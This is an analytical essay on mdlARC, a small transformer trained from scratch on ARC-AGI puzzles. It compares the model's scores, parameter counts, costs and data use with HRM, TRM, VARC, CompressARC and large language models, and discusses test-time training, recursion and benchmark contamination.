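ARC Prize's decisions are better evidence than one ambiguous sentence. Chollet and colleagues trace test-time training on ARC to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who were using it in 2023. Cole and Osman start with a language model that has already trained on ARC-like puzzles. For each new puzzle, they treat one of the example pairs as the test, which gives them a smaller puzzle with a known answer. They make many versions of this smaller puzzle by recolouring and rotating the grids and reordering the examples, briefly train the model on them, and then give it the real test input. This raised one model's private-set score from 13% to 39%, with voting used in both cases.

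An early version won the 2023 ARCathon, a predecessor of the ARC Prize competition. In 2024 the team behind it, MindsAI, had the highest score, 55.5%, but got no prize because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects, who also used test-time training, took first place. The same year, a team from MIT and Cornell reached 47.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) presented this as a verified high score and named test-time training as the method.

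| Year | System | What it trained on at test time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cole and Osman | each puzzle's example pairs | won the ARCathon |
| 2024 | the ARChitects | example pairs of the hidden puzzles | first place, 53.5% |
| 2024 | MIT and Cornell | example pairs of the hidden puzzles | verified at 47.5% |
| 2025 | HRM | example pairs of all the puzzles together | verified at 32% |
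| 2025 | CompressARC | one puzzle, including its test input | third paper prize |
| 2025 | TRM | example pairs of all the puzzles together | first paper prize, $50,000 |

The 2025 competition winner, NVARC, used test-time training as well. Its 24% was on ARC-AGI-2, while the scores in the table are on ARC-AGI-1.

Chollet and colleagues consider the method legitimate. In their report on the 2024 competition, they argue that ARC requires a system to adapt to each new puzzle, and that models with frozen weights can't do this.

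However, that report describes test-time training as making a different variant of the model for each puzzle, and approval of that practice doesn't automatically extend to one network that trains on all of them. The relevant precedents for mdlARC are HRM and TRM. TRM's prize is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges may not have considered joint training when they chose it. The 2025 report describes HRM and TRM as networks that learn from the examples of one specific puzzle, which is true of CompressARC but, as ARC Prize's own analysis shows, not of HRM. ARC Prize did examine joint training in HRM, found no leakage and published a verified score, so it would be hard for ARC Prize to reject mdlARC for the same practice.

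### A system built for one benchmark

A system can follow all the rules of a test without showing the ability the test is meant to measure. Chollet wants AI that can solve problems for which it was "neither explicitly designed nor trained". Mithil designed mdlARC for ARC puzzles and trained it only on them. It can't process text or grids with more than ten colours. TZubiri argued that putting the benchmark in the training set defeats its purpose, because the model becomes good at the benchmark rather than generally useful.

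Another reader argued that the method works only because ARC is small and well organised. Each example pair is labelled with its puzzle, and mdlARC receives that label as a puzzle embedding, so it doesn't have to work out which examples belong together. In ordinary life, much of the difficulty is in working out which past experiences are relevant to a new problem, and a language model has to do this all the time.

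Mithil replied that he doesn't claim to have built a general intelligence. He thinks the trained weights don't matter much, and that the general part is the procedure of finding a small dataset that covers a task, training on it, and continuing to train when new cases arrive. This is a reasonable hope, but parts of the procedure are specific to ARC. The three coordinates suit pairs of grids that line up, and the rotations and colour swaps work because most ARC rules still hold after them.

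He also argues that language models are no better in this respect, because AI companies train them on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues partly support him. They wrote in January 2026 that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their training data covered a subject, and that this had led to new forms of benchmark contamination. But a language model trained on ARC puzzles can also write code or summarise a contract, so its ARC score is only a small part of the case for it, while the case for mdlARC rests entirely on its ARC score.

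ARC Prize doesn't seem to exclude specialised systems. Its community leaderboard accepts only "general purpose" submissions, yet it lists HRM and TRM, which both have to train on the puzzles they solve. The 2020 winner was even more specialised because it used ready-made grid operations.

The objection is therefore a poor reason to disqualify mdlARC, though it does mean that 44% shouldn't be treated as a measure of general ability. Mithil could strengthen his case by using the same procedure on a small dataset unrelated to coloured grids. He told readers in September that he sees no reason it shouldn't work on more complex tasks, but that he hasn't proved it.

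## Comparison with other small networks trained on the puzzles

Mithil's charts compare mdlARC with HRM, TRM and CompressARC, three networks that also start from random weights and learn only from ARC-style puzzles. The vision transformer VARC and the plain transformers that N8Programs published in August 2026 belong in the same group. On the public evaluation set, mdlARC scores about the same as HRM and TRM, far higher than CompressARC and well below VARC.

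HRM and TRM process each puzzle many times before answering. Their success persuaded many researchers that this repetition, called recursion, was the key to ARC, but Mithil thinks mdlARC shows otherwise. He also thinks HRM and TRM are much bigger than their developers say.

### How the other networks work

**HRM** has two transformer modules of four layers each. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents the design as inspired by the brain, with one module for slow, abstract planning and another for fast, detailed work. In each round, the fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates its own once, and the network runs this sequence twice. It then produces a complete output grid and a score used to decide whether to stop. If it continues, both states carry over to the next round, up to a total of 16 rounds. A puzzle can therefore pass through 384 layers of processing,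 although HRM has weights for only eight.

**TRM** is a simplification of HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single network of two layers. It works with three things: the input *x*, the current answer *y*, and a latent state *z*, which is a set of numbers the network can use as scratch paper. One cycle consists of

*z* ← net(*x* + *y* + *z*), six times

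*y* ← net(*y* + *z*), once

Three cycles make one refinement step, and the network takes up to 16 steps. After every step in training, the program compares *y* with the correct grid and adjusts the weights, a method called deep supervision. The network therefore learns to improve a half-finished answer. In the miniature puzzle, *y* might stand for 8 8 / 0 8 after the first step and 8 8 / 8 8 after the second.

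HRM and TRM fill in all the cells of the output at once, whereas mdlARC writes them one at a time. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) reports that HRM and TRM train on the 960 puzzles described earlier, which contain 3,988 pairs before augmentation.

**CompressARC**, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a new network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, using only that puzzle. It applies the MDL principle directly. The network is a decoder that turns a short code into the puzzle's grids, and the loss adds the bits needed for the code to the bits needed to correct the decoder's mistakes. A further penalty keeps the decoder simple. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070, a gaming card, according to ARC Prize (2025).

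**VARC** treats a puzzle as image-to-image translation, as when a network turns a photograph into a map of the objects in it. It enlarges the input grid by a random factor and places it at a random spot on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas. It then cuts the canvas into 1,024 patches of 2 by 2 pixels and predicts the colour of every output pixel in a single pass. Hu and colleagues first trained it on about 400,000 pairs of input and output grids, nearly all made by RE-ARC, a program that generates new examples of the 400 training puzzles. VARC then adapts to each evaluation puzzle separately, which takes about 70 seconds on one graphics card.

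**The N8Programs networks** are ordinary language-model transformers with 7, 50 or 440 million parameters, trained from scratch on sequences of grid tokens.

| System | Trainable parameters | Training data | Recursion | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-1, hidden | ARC-AGI-2, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M, plus 449M in embeddings | 960 puzzles | yes | 40.3% | 32% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7M, plus 449M in embeddings | 960 puzzles | yes | 44.6% | 40%, if the set was hidden | 7.8% |
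| CompressARC | 76,000 per puzzle | one puzzle at a time | no | 20% | none reported | about 4% |
| VARC | 18M | 400 puzzles with generated examples, then one at a time | no | 54.5% | none reported | 8.3% |
| N8Programs | 50M | 3 billion tokens, then the evaluation puzzles | no | 47.75% | none reported | none reported |
| mdlARC | 28M in December, perhaps 55M now | about 1,000 puzzles | no | 44% | none reported | 7% |

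The figure of 55 million parameters for mdlARC is an estimate that assumes Mithil doubled the number of layers and kept their width. ARC Prize retrained TRM with the public code and got the 40% in the table, along with 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2. It is unclear which set of puzzles either score comes from, so HRM's 32% is the only score in the table that definitely comes from hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

The table can't rank the designs because the networks' training data differs too much. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) makes this point about VARC and TRM. Training a network from scratch on an evaluation puzzle with hundreds of altered copies is harder than adapting a pretrained network with a dozen. The VARC variant closest to mdlARC adapted to all the evaluation puzzles together and scored 44.8%.

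### How many parameters TRM has

Jolicoeur-Martineau's headline figure for TRM is 7 million parameters. In December, Mithil wrote that this left out the puzzle embeddings and conservatively estimated the total at more than 300 million.

The TRM paper contains enough information to check this. Each altered copy of a puzzle has its own embedding, as described earlier, and the network's vectors have 512 entries. With 960 puzzles and up to 1,000 altered copies of each, plus the original, that makes

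960 × 1,001 × 512 = 492 million

Neri and colleagues counted the parameters in the official code:

| | Network | Puzzle embeddings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27,276,290 | 448,720,384 | 475,996,674 |
| TRM | 6,829,058 | 448,719,872 | 455,548,930 |

TRM's embedding table works out to 876,406 vectors of 512 numbers each, slightly below the calculated maximum because some puzzles have fewer than 1,000 distinct copies. More than 98% of the numbers that TRM learns are in the embeddings, so Mithil was right, though his estimate was too low.

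The 7 million figure is still meaningful because TRM uses only one of those vectors each time it processes a grid. That figure covers the network that does the computing, while 456 million includes everything that training adjusts. Mithil's suggested label, "7M 'active' weights", would be fair.

He also argues that having so many embeddings makes TRM more like a lookup table. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM depends on them, using the trained network that ARC Prize had published. The network solved 40% of the public evaluation puzzles with the correct puzzle identifiers, but none when they replaced the identifiers with random ones or a single blank one.

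The result from Roye-Azar and colleagues is less damaging to TRM than it sounds. Like mdlARC, TRM doesn't receive the example pairs when it answers, so it applies the wrong rule when given the wrong identifier. The embedding table can't contain the hidden answers, because TRM never trains on them. mdlARC still scores 24% without its embeddings, but that doesn't show that TRM depends on its embeddings more. Roye-Azar and colleagues swapped the identifiers in a finished network, while mdlARC's 24% presumably comes from a network trained without embeddings from the start.

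Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each embedding may be a key to a stored program, which the small network carries out. If so, a trained TRM should be able to learn new puzzles by learning new embeddings alone. But *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* reports a score close to zero for this approach in the experiment mentioned earlier.

Parameter counts are a poor basis for ranking these systems. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Mithil claimed that his 28-million-parameter model beat TRM and HRM more than tenfold in performance per parameter. The ratio to TRM is about ten if all of TRM's parameters are counted. By the same measure, CompressARC, which scores 20% with 76,000 parameters, beats Mithil's model by a factor of more than 250. But CompressARC trains 400 separate networks to get that score, and if all 30 million of their parameters are counted, it falls behind Mithil's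 model. Counted that way, VARC adjusts 7.2 billion parameters.

### The case for recursion

Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion, which applies a tiny network repeatedly, helps because training data is scarce. A large network trained on few examples tends to overfit, or memorise them. Recursion adds layers of processing without adding weights that could be used to memorise the examples. Jolicoeur-Martineau acknowledges that nobody has explained why recursion helps so much compared with using a larger and deeper network.

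The paper's best evidence comes from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles with 1,000 training examples. The full TRM solves 87.4% of the test puzzles, and a version with fewer repetitions solves 73.7%. A version with four layers and half as many inner repetitions, which keeps the total depth about the same, solves 79.5%. An ordinary network of 27 million parameters that predicts the answer directly solves none.

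On ARC-AGI-1, the same kind of direct prediction scores 21.0%, compared with 40.3% for HRM and 44.6% for TRM. The paper's step-by-step ablations are all on Sudoku, and there is good reason to doubt that their results carry over to ARC-AGI-1. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku, which replaces attention with a simpler mechanism, scores only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The version with attention does much better there, though it does worse on Sudoku.

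ARC Prize called refinement loops the central theme of AI progress in 2025 and added that "refinement is intelligence". It defines a refinement loop very broadly, as any process that repeatedly changes a program in response to feedback. This includes searches in which a language model rewrites its own code, long chains of reasoning in a chatbot, and CompressARC, where the only loop is ordinary training on the puzzle. mdlARC also qualifies, because it adjusts its weights thousands of times on the example pairs before it answers. It can therefore be a counterexample only to the narrower claim that the network itself needs to be recursive.

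### What drives HRM's score

ARC Prize's analysis of HRM had already weakened the narrower claim. It replaced HRM's two modules with a regular transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also uses more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the difference. Changing the number of updates in either of HRM's modules lowered the score.

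The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Jolicoeur-Martineau, summarising the same analysis, gives 19% without repeated rounds and 39% with them. The 19% is close to the 21% for direct prediction, so the outer loop probably explains why HRM scores higher than that baseline.

Most of the loop's benefit comes from using it during training. ARC Prize trained a network with 16 rounds and then let it use only one to answer. It still scored more than 15 points higher than a network that used one round for both training and answering. Using extra rounds to answer added much less.

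TRM behaves in a similar way. Roye-Azar and colleagues read out its answer after each recursion step and found that it scored 38.25% after the first step and 40.5% after the last. Voting over 1,000 altered copies raised the score much more, from 29.25% to 40%. The trained TRM seems to do most of its solving on ARC in the first step, even though its inventor designed it to improve its answer gradually.

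Recursion may be mainly a good way to train a network, at least on ARC. *Universal Reasoning Model* attributes HRM's gains largely to recurrence rather than to the hierarchy of two modules, which fits ARC Prize's results. Every extra round also adds computation, so these experiments can't show whether more computation in some other form would have worked just as well.

### Whether mdlARC settles the dispute

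mdlARC has no recursion. Each token passes once through eight different layers, and the model scores 44%. **That is enough to refute the claim that a small network trained on the puzzles needs recursion to reach TRM's level.** Mithil wasn't the first to show this. Hu and colleagues had published VARC in 2025, and a version with only 6 million parameters scores 44.4%, almost exactly the same as TRM. A convolutional network, an older type of image network, reached 48.3% in the same study. VARC's generated examples make it a less clean comparison, because HRM and TRM didn't have them. mdlARC's training data is much closer to theirs.

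These results also suggest why direct prediction looked so weak. Hu and colleagues began with a simple version of VARC that scored 26.8%. Encoding rows and columns separately raised the score to 43.0%, and adding the canvas with its random shifts and enlargements raised it to 54.5%. A plain transformer can evidently score in the twenties because it represents the grids badly, and the gains credited to recursion in HRM and TRM may have come from making up for this.

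In the finished post, Mithil says there aren't enough ablations to prove that recursion matters. The only benefit he accepts as confirmed is that a recursive network gets more computation out of each time the graphics card fetches its weights from memory. He is harsher in the earlier draft, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, where he calls it bad science to credit a feature with a system's performance unless you are very sure that no system could do as well without it.

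That standard is too strict. Suppose recursion adds 10 points to TRM, and 3D positions add 10 points to a different design that, without them, would score the same as TRM without recursion. The two systems would then get the same score, which would show that neither feature is necessary to reach it, even though both are useful. Mithil's own conclusion about 3D positions would fail his test, because VARC doesn't use them and scores higher than mdlARC.

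mdlARC also differs from TRM in too many other ways for the equal scores to say much about recursion. It has perhaps eight times as many weights in its network, a different optimiser, one embedding per puzzle instead of one per copy, and a different way of encoding position. It also writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. For a 10 by 10 grid, that means about 110 passes through the network. TRM has to make all the cells agree with each other in one pass, so it may need recursion for something that mdlARC gets from writing in sequence. VARC manages without either, although it had far more examples to learn from.

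The best test would be to add recursion to mdlARC and change nothing else. One could run its eight layers twice with the same weights and compare the result with the original model given the same total computing time. At 90 minutes per run, this would be an easy experiment, but Mithil hasn't published one. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) did something similar, converting a standard transformer step by step into a version of TRM that generates one token at a time. It advises against pursuing that particular model.

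The same test is much harder to run on TRM. Neri and colleagues tried adding another level of recursion to HRM, TRM and a related network, but could run only a fraction of the usual training. Their standard TRM solved none of the 400 evaluation puzzles after 50,000 training steps. At 32 examples per step, that was less than 1% of the examples in a full run. Because every version scored close to zero, they couldn't tell whether the extra level helped.

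Outside ARC, the evidence that recursion helps is much stronger. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) found that recursive networks did far better than a non-recursive one on Sudoku and mazes, but that the non-recursive network was already competitive on ARC-AGI-1. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that recursive networks kept correcting cells over 16 steps, while a plain transformer did not improve. That comparison was probably not on ARC, which the paper reports using only to study the network's internal representations.

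Recursion may help less on ARC than on Sudoku because the puzzles are hard for different reasons. In Sudoku, filling in one cell narrows the options for others, so a solution can require a long chain of deductions. In many ARC puzzles, the hard part is finding the rule, which can then be applied in a few steps. HRM, TRM and mdlARC find the rule during training, so recursion may add little when they answer.

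### How much test-time training adds

For both the N8Programs networks and mdlARC, it matters how much of the score comes from training on the evaluation puzzles. The 50-million-parameter N8Programs network solves 9% of the puzzles without this training and 47.75% with it. The training may not account for the whole gain of nearly 39 points, because N8Programs also changed how the network answered. The 9% comes from one guess on the original version of each puzzle. For the 47.75%, the network produced 128 candidate answers from altered versions and got two attempts.

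| | One guess | 128 candidates, two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without test-time training | 9% | not published |
| With test-time training | not published | 47.75% |

Either of the missing figures would help separate the effects. Hu and colleagues measured VARC's steps one at a time, which gives some idea of what to expect. Voting raises VARC's score from 35.9% to 49.8%, and a second attempt brings it to 54.5%. If the N8Programs network gains proportionally as much from these two steps, its single guess after test-time training would be right about 31% of the time. Test-time training would then account for about 22 of the 39 points, and voting and the second attempt for the rest.

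The 51.5% mentioned earlier comes from pooling the candidate answers of three separately adapted copies. N8Programs also trained a second network to judge which candidates were correct, but that network did no better than simple voting.

Without test-time training, the larger plain transformers score higher. After 3.4 billion tokens of training, the 7-million-parameter network solves 4.4% of the puzzles and the 50-million one solves 8.5%. The 440-million one solves 9.25% after 0.8 billion tokens. VARC improved from 44.4% to 54.5% when Hu and colleagues tripled its size to 18 million parameters, then fell to 53.0% at 66 million. Jolicoeur-Martineau's finding that a smaller network does better therefore doesn't seem to hold for plain transformers on ARC, at least below about 20 million parameters.

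### TRM within the competition's limits

TRM's full training takes far too long for the ARC Prize competition. It needs about two days on four H100 GPUs, while the competition allows 12 hours on four much slower L4s. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, Ronan McGovern estimates that the competition allows about 1/32 of the computation needed.

McGovern's solution was to do most of the training in advance. He trained a TRM on public puzzles for 48 hours, then trained it for 12,500 more steps on the hidden puzzles' example pairs during the competition. A full run takes about 750,000 steps. This model scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 6.67% on the semi-private ones. Training a TRM on one set of puzzles therefore helps it learn new ones faster.

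Longer training didn't help. A second model, trained for twice as long on more puzzles, scored 4.25%. A third, trained for ten times as long on a small set of hard puzzles, scored 1.27%. These differences are only a few puzzles, so the ranking of the first two models could be due to chance. The 10% could also be due to chance, since nearly the same recipe had given Jolicoeur-Martineau 7.8%.

mdlARC needs no such preparation, and that is its clearest practical advantage over TRM.

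### Higher scores and a harder test

At least one recursive network, the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) from December 2025, scores well above mdlARC. URM repeatedly applies one shared block of layers. Neri and colleagues give its published score on ARC-AGI-1 as 53.8% with a single attempt, nearly what VARC gets with two. Its lead of almost ten points over mdlARC is too large to be chance. URM has twice as many network parameters as TRM and the same huge table of embeddings. In September 2026, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* presented a newer recursive network that beat both TRM and URM on nearly all of the paper's tests.

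None of these scores shows that a network has fully learned the rules. An ARC puzzle usually has only one test input, so a network can get it right with a rule that works for that grid and fails on others. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested for this using a much larger version of ConceptARC with ten test inputs per puzzle. TRM, trained from scratch on this collection with its default settings, got 7.43% of the test inputs right but solved all ten for only 0.1% of the puzzles. VARC solved all ten for 2%. TRM did better than VARC on only two concepts, including counting, where the study suggests that recursion may help.

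## Cost and data use compared with large language models

### What 67 cents pays for

Spread over 400 puzzles, 67 cents comes to about 0.17 cents per puzzle, or 0.38 cents for each of the 176 that mdlARC solved. But nobody can buy a single answer at that price, because the model has to finish its training before it can answer anything. The cost per puzzle is

*T*/*n* + *a*

where *T* is the cost of training, *n* is the number of puzzles that share it, and *a* is the cost of answering one. Mithil doesn't say how the 67 cents divide between training and answering. In the December version, answering took a third of the total. If that share still holds, *T* is about 45 cents and *a* is about 0.06 cents, so one puzzle on its own would cost about 45 cents. A puzzle that turned up the day after a run would cost about the same again, because Mithil would have to retrain the model.

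The price also depends on where you rent the card. Mithil's price comes from vast.ai, a marketplace for graphics cards. GPU-hours, the number of cards times the hours they run, are a steadier measure because they don't depend on rental prices.

| Run | Card | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| mdlARC, 44% version | RTX 5090 | 1.5 | $0.67 |
| mdlARC, December version | A100 | 2.9 | $1.80 |
| TRM, training only | H100 | 192 | about $440 |

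The December README, *27.5% on ARC-AGI in just $2 using a 28M transformer*, breaks the $1.80 cost into $1.20 for 127 minutes of training and $0.60 for 49 minutes of answering. The newer version uses about half the GPU-hours, on a card that is cheaper to rent.

The figures for TRM assume two days of training on four H100s at $2.30 per GPU-hour. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Mithil put TRM's training at three days or more and claimed his own model was 333 times cheaper to train. He doesn't show the calculation, but three days on four cards is 288 GPU-hours, which costs about 333 times $2 at that rate. Assuming two days, the December version is about 220 times cheaper than TRM and the 44% version about 660 times cheaper.

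Part of that 660-fold difference in cost comes from the low rent of a gaming card. The estimates mentioned earlier were both for the competition's four L4 cards. McGovern estimated that TRM would take 32 times the competition's 12 hours, or 384 hours, and Mithil estimated that mdlARC would take slightly more than an hour and a half. On the same hardware, TRM would therefore still take roughly 200 to 250 times as long to reach about the same score.

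### Why leaderboard prices leave out pretraining

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the organisation's charts plot each system's score against its cost per puzzle, as a measure of efficiency. For a language model, that cost is what a customer would pay at public retail prices, usually set per million tokens, according to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*. Training costs aren't listed separately, and the policy doesn't limit the money or computing power developers use for pretraining.

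Including pretraining would be hard, because there is no obvious way to decide how much of its cost belongs to one puzzle. If a company spends $100 million on training a model, dividing that among 400 ARC puzzles gives $250,000 per puzzle, while dividing it among 100 billion customer requests gives a tenth of a cent per request. Retail prices presumably cover some of the training cost already, since the company has to earn the money back, but outsiders can't tell how much.

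For mdlARC the question is simpler. The model exists only to solve these puzzles, so its whole training cost belongs to them.

In December Mithil plotted mdlARC on the same chart as language models, by cost per puzzle. He boasted that training mdlARC and using it to answer the puzzles cost less in total than answering alone costs with most language-model methods. Critics objected that dividing the cost by 400 made a single joint training run look cheaper than it was. Mithil replied that ARC Prize treats TRM the same way, and that he had been generous to count training at all. But he conceded that the comparison was "apples to oranges".

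The chart in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* shows lifetime cost, which is the price of training from scratch plus answering every puzzle, and includes only networks that train in a similar way. Mithil also argues that language models' scores on the public puzzles are useless because the answers are on the internet. These are good reasons for a separate chart, but it leaves out the systems with by far the highest scores.

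### What current language models score

The best language models have nearly solved both benchmarks. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists no costs, with an older model's scores and costs from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI, November 2026) | 98.5% | not listed | 95.8% | not listed |
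| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, November 2026) | 98.5% | not listed | 94.2% | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | 98.5% | not listed | 93.8% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| mdlARC (public puzzles) | 44% | $0.0017 | 7% | not given |

**These scores far exceed mdlARC's 44%.** ARC Prize tests language models on the semi-private set, which on ARC-AGI-1 is harder than the public one, so the true gap is probably larger. Less expensive models also score higher than mdlARC. Of the 37 entries with an ARC-AGI-1 score that ARC Prize lists from June to November 2026, only Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 22.7%, is below 44%. Mithil's post is still subtitled with the claim that mdlARC beats "many LLMs", which is true of older models and ones that answer without reasoning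 first, but of very few recent ones.

Opus 4.8 on low effort costs 67 cents per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the same as mdlARC's entire run. Someone with one puzzle to solve would save little by training mdlARC and would be half as likely to get the right answer. For 400 puzzles, Opus would cost $268, or about 76 cents per correct answer, which is 200 times as much as mdlARC. But Opus would also solve many puzzles that mdlARC can't.

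Language models can be much cheaper than this when they run on rented hardware. The winner of the 2025 competition spent 20 cents on computing per puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues. The much higher-scoring 2026 entry that Frieder describes had the same limits on hardware and time, so it probably cost about the same to run. Neither figure includes the cost of earlier training. The 2026 entry is built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose developers paid for the pretraining.

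### What more spending would buy

One Hacker News reader asked what mdlARC would achieve for $67 instead of 67 cents. Mithil answered that the score seems to grow logarithmically with computing power, as it does for most models, and eventually plateaus. He called 44% for 67 cents a good place to stop. Larger runs would bring new problems such as unstable training, and he didn't have the money to test them properly.

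In a logarithmic relationship, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. Mithil hasn't published the curve, so it is unclear how many points that would be for mdlARC. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. That is about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in computing power. If mdlARC gained points at the same rate, $67 would buy a score of about 55%, unless it reached the plateau first. But the rate for a small network in training could be quite different from the rate for a language model that uses more computing power to answer.

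Another reader called the 67-cent figure misleading because people might assume that $100 would buy a far better result. That complaint is unfair, because the price of one run doesn't predict the result of another. Language models have diminishing returns too. Opus 4.8 gained 9.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 from low to medium effort, but only 0.4 more from medium to high.

The 44% version of mdlARC is its best improvement so far, and it costs almost two thirds less than the December version. Mithil thinks hand-written GPU code could make the model another ten times cheaper.

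### Whether language models learned from ARC-like puzzles

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it learns from narrower material, for instance by being rewarded for correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Mithil believes that post-training now drives language models' ARC scores, and that those scores probably depend on how many synthetic ARC puzzles the companies use. On this view, the models have learned to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general.

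Mithil infers this from the order of events. Early language models scored very poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so pretraining alone had not taught them general reasoning. The success of o3-preview (which his post calls o1) then suggested to him that a model can learn any task in post-training, given enough data. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, scores fell sharply, even for reasoning models. He argues that a general ability would have carried over from the first benchmark to the second. Reasoning models have since improved on ARC-AGI-2, while base models, by his account, still score in single digits.

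The sharp drop in scores on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence, because its puzzles are also harder, and a model may score lower on them with the same general ability. The gap between base models and reasoning models suggests that post-training matters. But it doesn't show that ARC puzzles were the important part of that training, since practice on mathematics and code could also teach a model to form a hypothesis and check it.

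There is better evidence that large language models have been exposed to ARC. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on the ARC-AGI-1 public training set. This is allowed, and mdlARC trains on the same puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or any colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's displays use for those digits. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model.

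Chollet and colleagues think this leads to a new kind of overfitting. A private test set exposes ordinary overfitting, but a reasoning model can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those it learned from. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model with a lot of ARC-like training can do well on both and still fail on something truly unfamiliar. They assert that this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether companies do it on purpose or how much it raises the scores.

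Their account only partly supports Mithil, because they also regard the ability to adapt as real progress and a sign of some fluid intelligence. The colour names are weaker evidence than Mithil needs, because a model could learn them from web pages about ARC without practising on synthetic puzzles.

Some gains on ARC can't come from post-training. The company Poetiq wrote a program that makes Gemini 3 Pro check and refine its answers, which raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31, without changing the model's weights. Opus 4.8's weights also stayed the same when it gained ten points from thinking longer. Post-training may have taught these models how to use the extra time, but the amount of ARC data can't explain the difference between two runs of one model. Frieder, whose entry included a version with further reinforcement learning,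 credits its score to many choices working together rather than any single one.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with interactive games, are harder for Mithil's theory to explain. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard software and 100% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. However, OpenAI may have trained the model on similar games.

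So leading models have very likely learned from ARC material. Mithil's claim that synthetic ARC puzzles explain most of their scores is a guess, and he words it as one. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without ARC-like puzzles and compare the results. Only the companies that build these models could do that at full scale.

### How little data mdlARC uses

Mithil's main goal is sample efficiency, and mdlARC needs very little data by a simple count. The December version trained on the same 960 puzzles as HRM and TRM. Those puzzles contain 3,988 pairs of grids, which would total about 7 million cells even if every grid were 30 by 30. Large language models learn from trillions of tokens, at least a hundred thousand times as much data.

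Augmentation makes the training data harder to count. With 800 versions of each puzzle, there are as many as 3.2 million pairs. A short program can generate the copies from the originals, so they add no new observations, but they do reflect Mithil's knowledge that a puzzle usually still makes sense after a rotation or colour swap. Without the copies, the network would have to learn this from the puzzles. One can fairly say that mdlARC learns from about a thousand puzzles and a few hand-written facts about what can change in them. Mithil lists the smaller number of copies in the 44% version as a gain in sample efficiency.

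The hand-chosen coordinates, which added 20 points in Mithil's ablation, are also extra knowledge. He calls them the most obvious representation, and they describe only the layout of the grids, not the rules of the puzzles. In ARC Prize's tests, language models receive each grid as nested lists of numbers and have to work out from the text which cells are above one another. Mithil has written that designing such assumptions into a model is bad, so the coordinates are a mild compromise by his own standard.

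Language models are sample-inefficient, as Mithil says, if you count the data used to train them. A language model uses vastly more data than mdlARC over its lifetime, but once trained, it can solve a new puzzle from about three example pairs without changing any weights. mdlARC needs those same pairs, altered copies of them, and a training run. People also need only a few examples, but they bring years of experience to the puzzle, as one Hacker News reader pointed out to another who had praised human sample efficiency.

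The fairest comparison is with other networks trained from scratch on the same puzzles. TRM had nearly the same data as mdlARC and got nearly the same score, so **mdlARC's clear advantage over TRM is in computing cost, not sample efficiency**. To show that mdlARC is also more sample-efficient, Mithil would have to train both networks on, say, 100, 300 and 900 puzzles and find that mdlARC's score fell less with fewer puzzles. He hasn't published results from such a test for either network.

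### A cheap specialist and an expensive generalist

The price comparison also leaves out the other work a language model can do for the money. One Hacker News critic asked Mithil to imagine secretly replacing Opus with his model in everyday use, where the critic said it would obviously fail at once. The critic took this as proof that mdlARC had scored well on the benchmark at the expense of the benchmark's purpose.

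ARC Prize addresses this problem for commercial models by requiring that any commercial service on its verified leaderboard come from a company with more than $10 million in monthly revenue. The idea is that a company with that many paying customers has to build a model that is good at more than ARC. mdlARC has no customers, so only the benchmark tests its abilities.

Mithil replies that he never claimed general ability and only wanted to show how well a plain transformer can do on this benchmark without pretraining. That is enough to defend the 44% score, but it also means the low price is not evidence that specialised networks could replace language models in other work.

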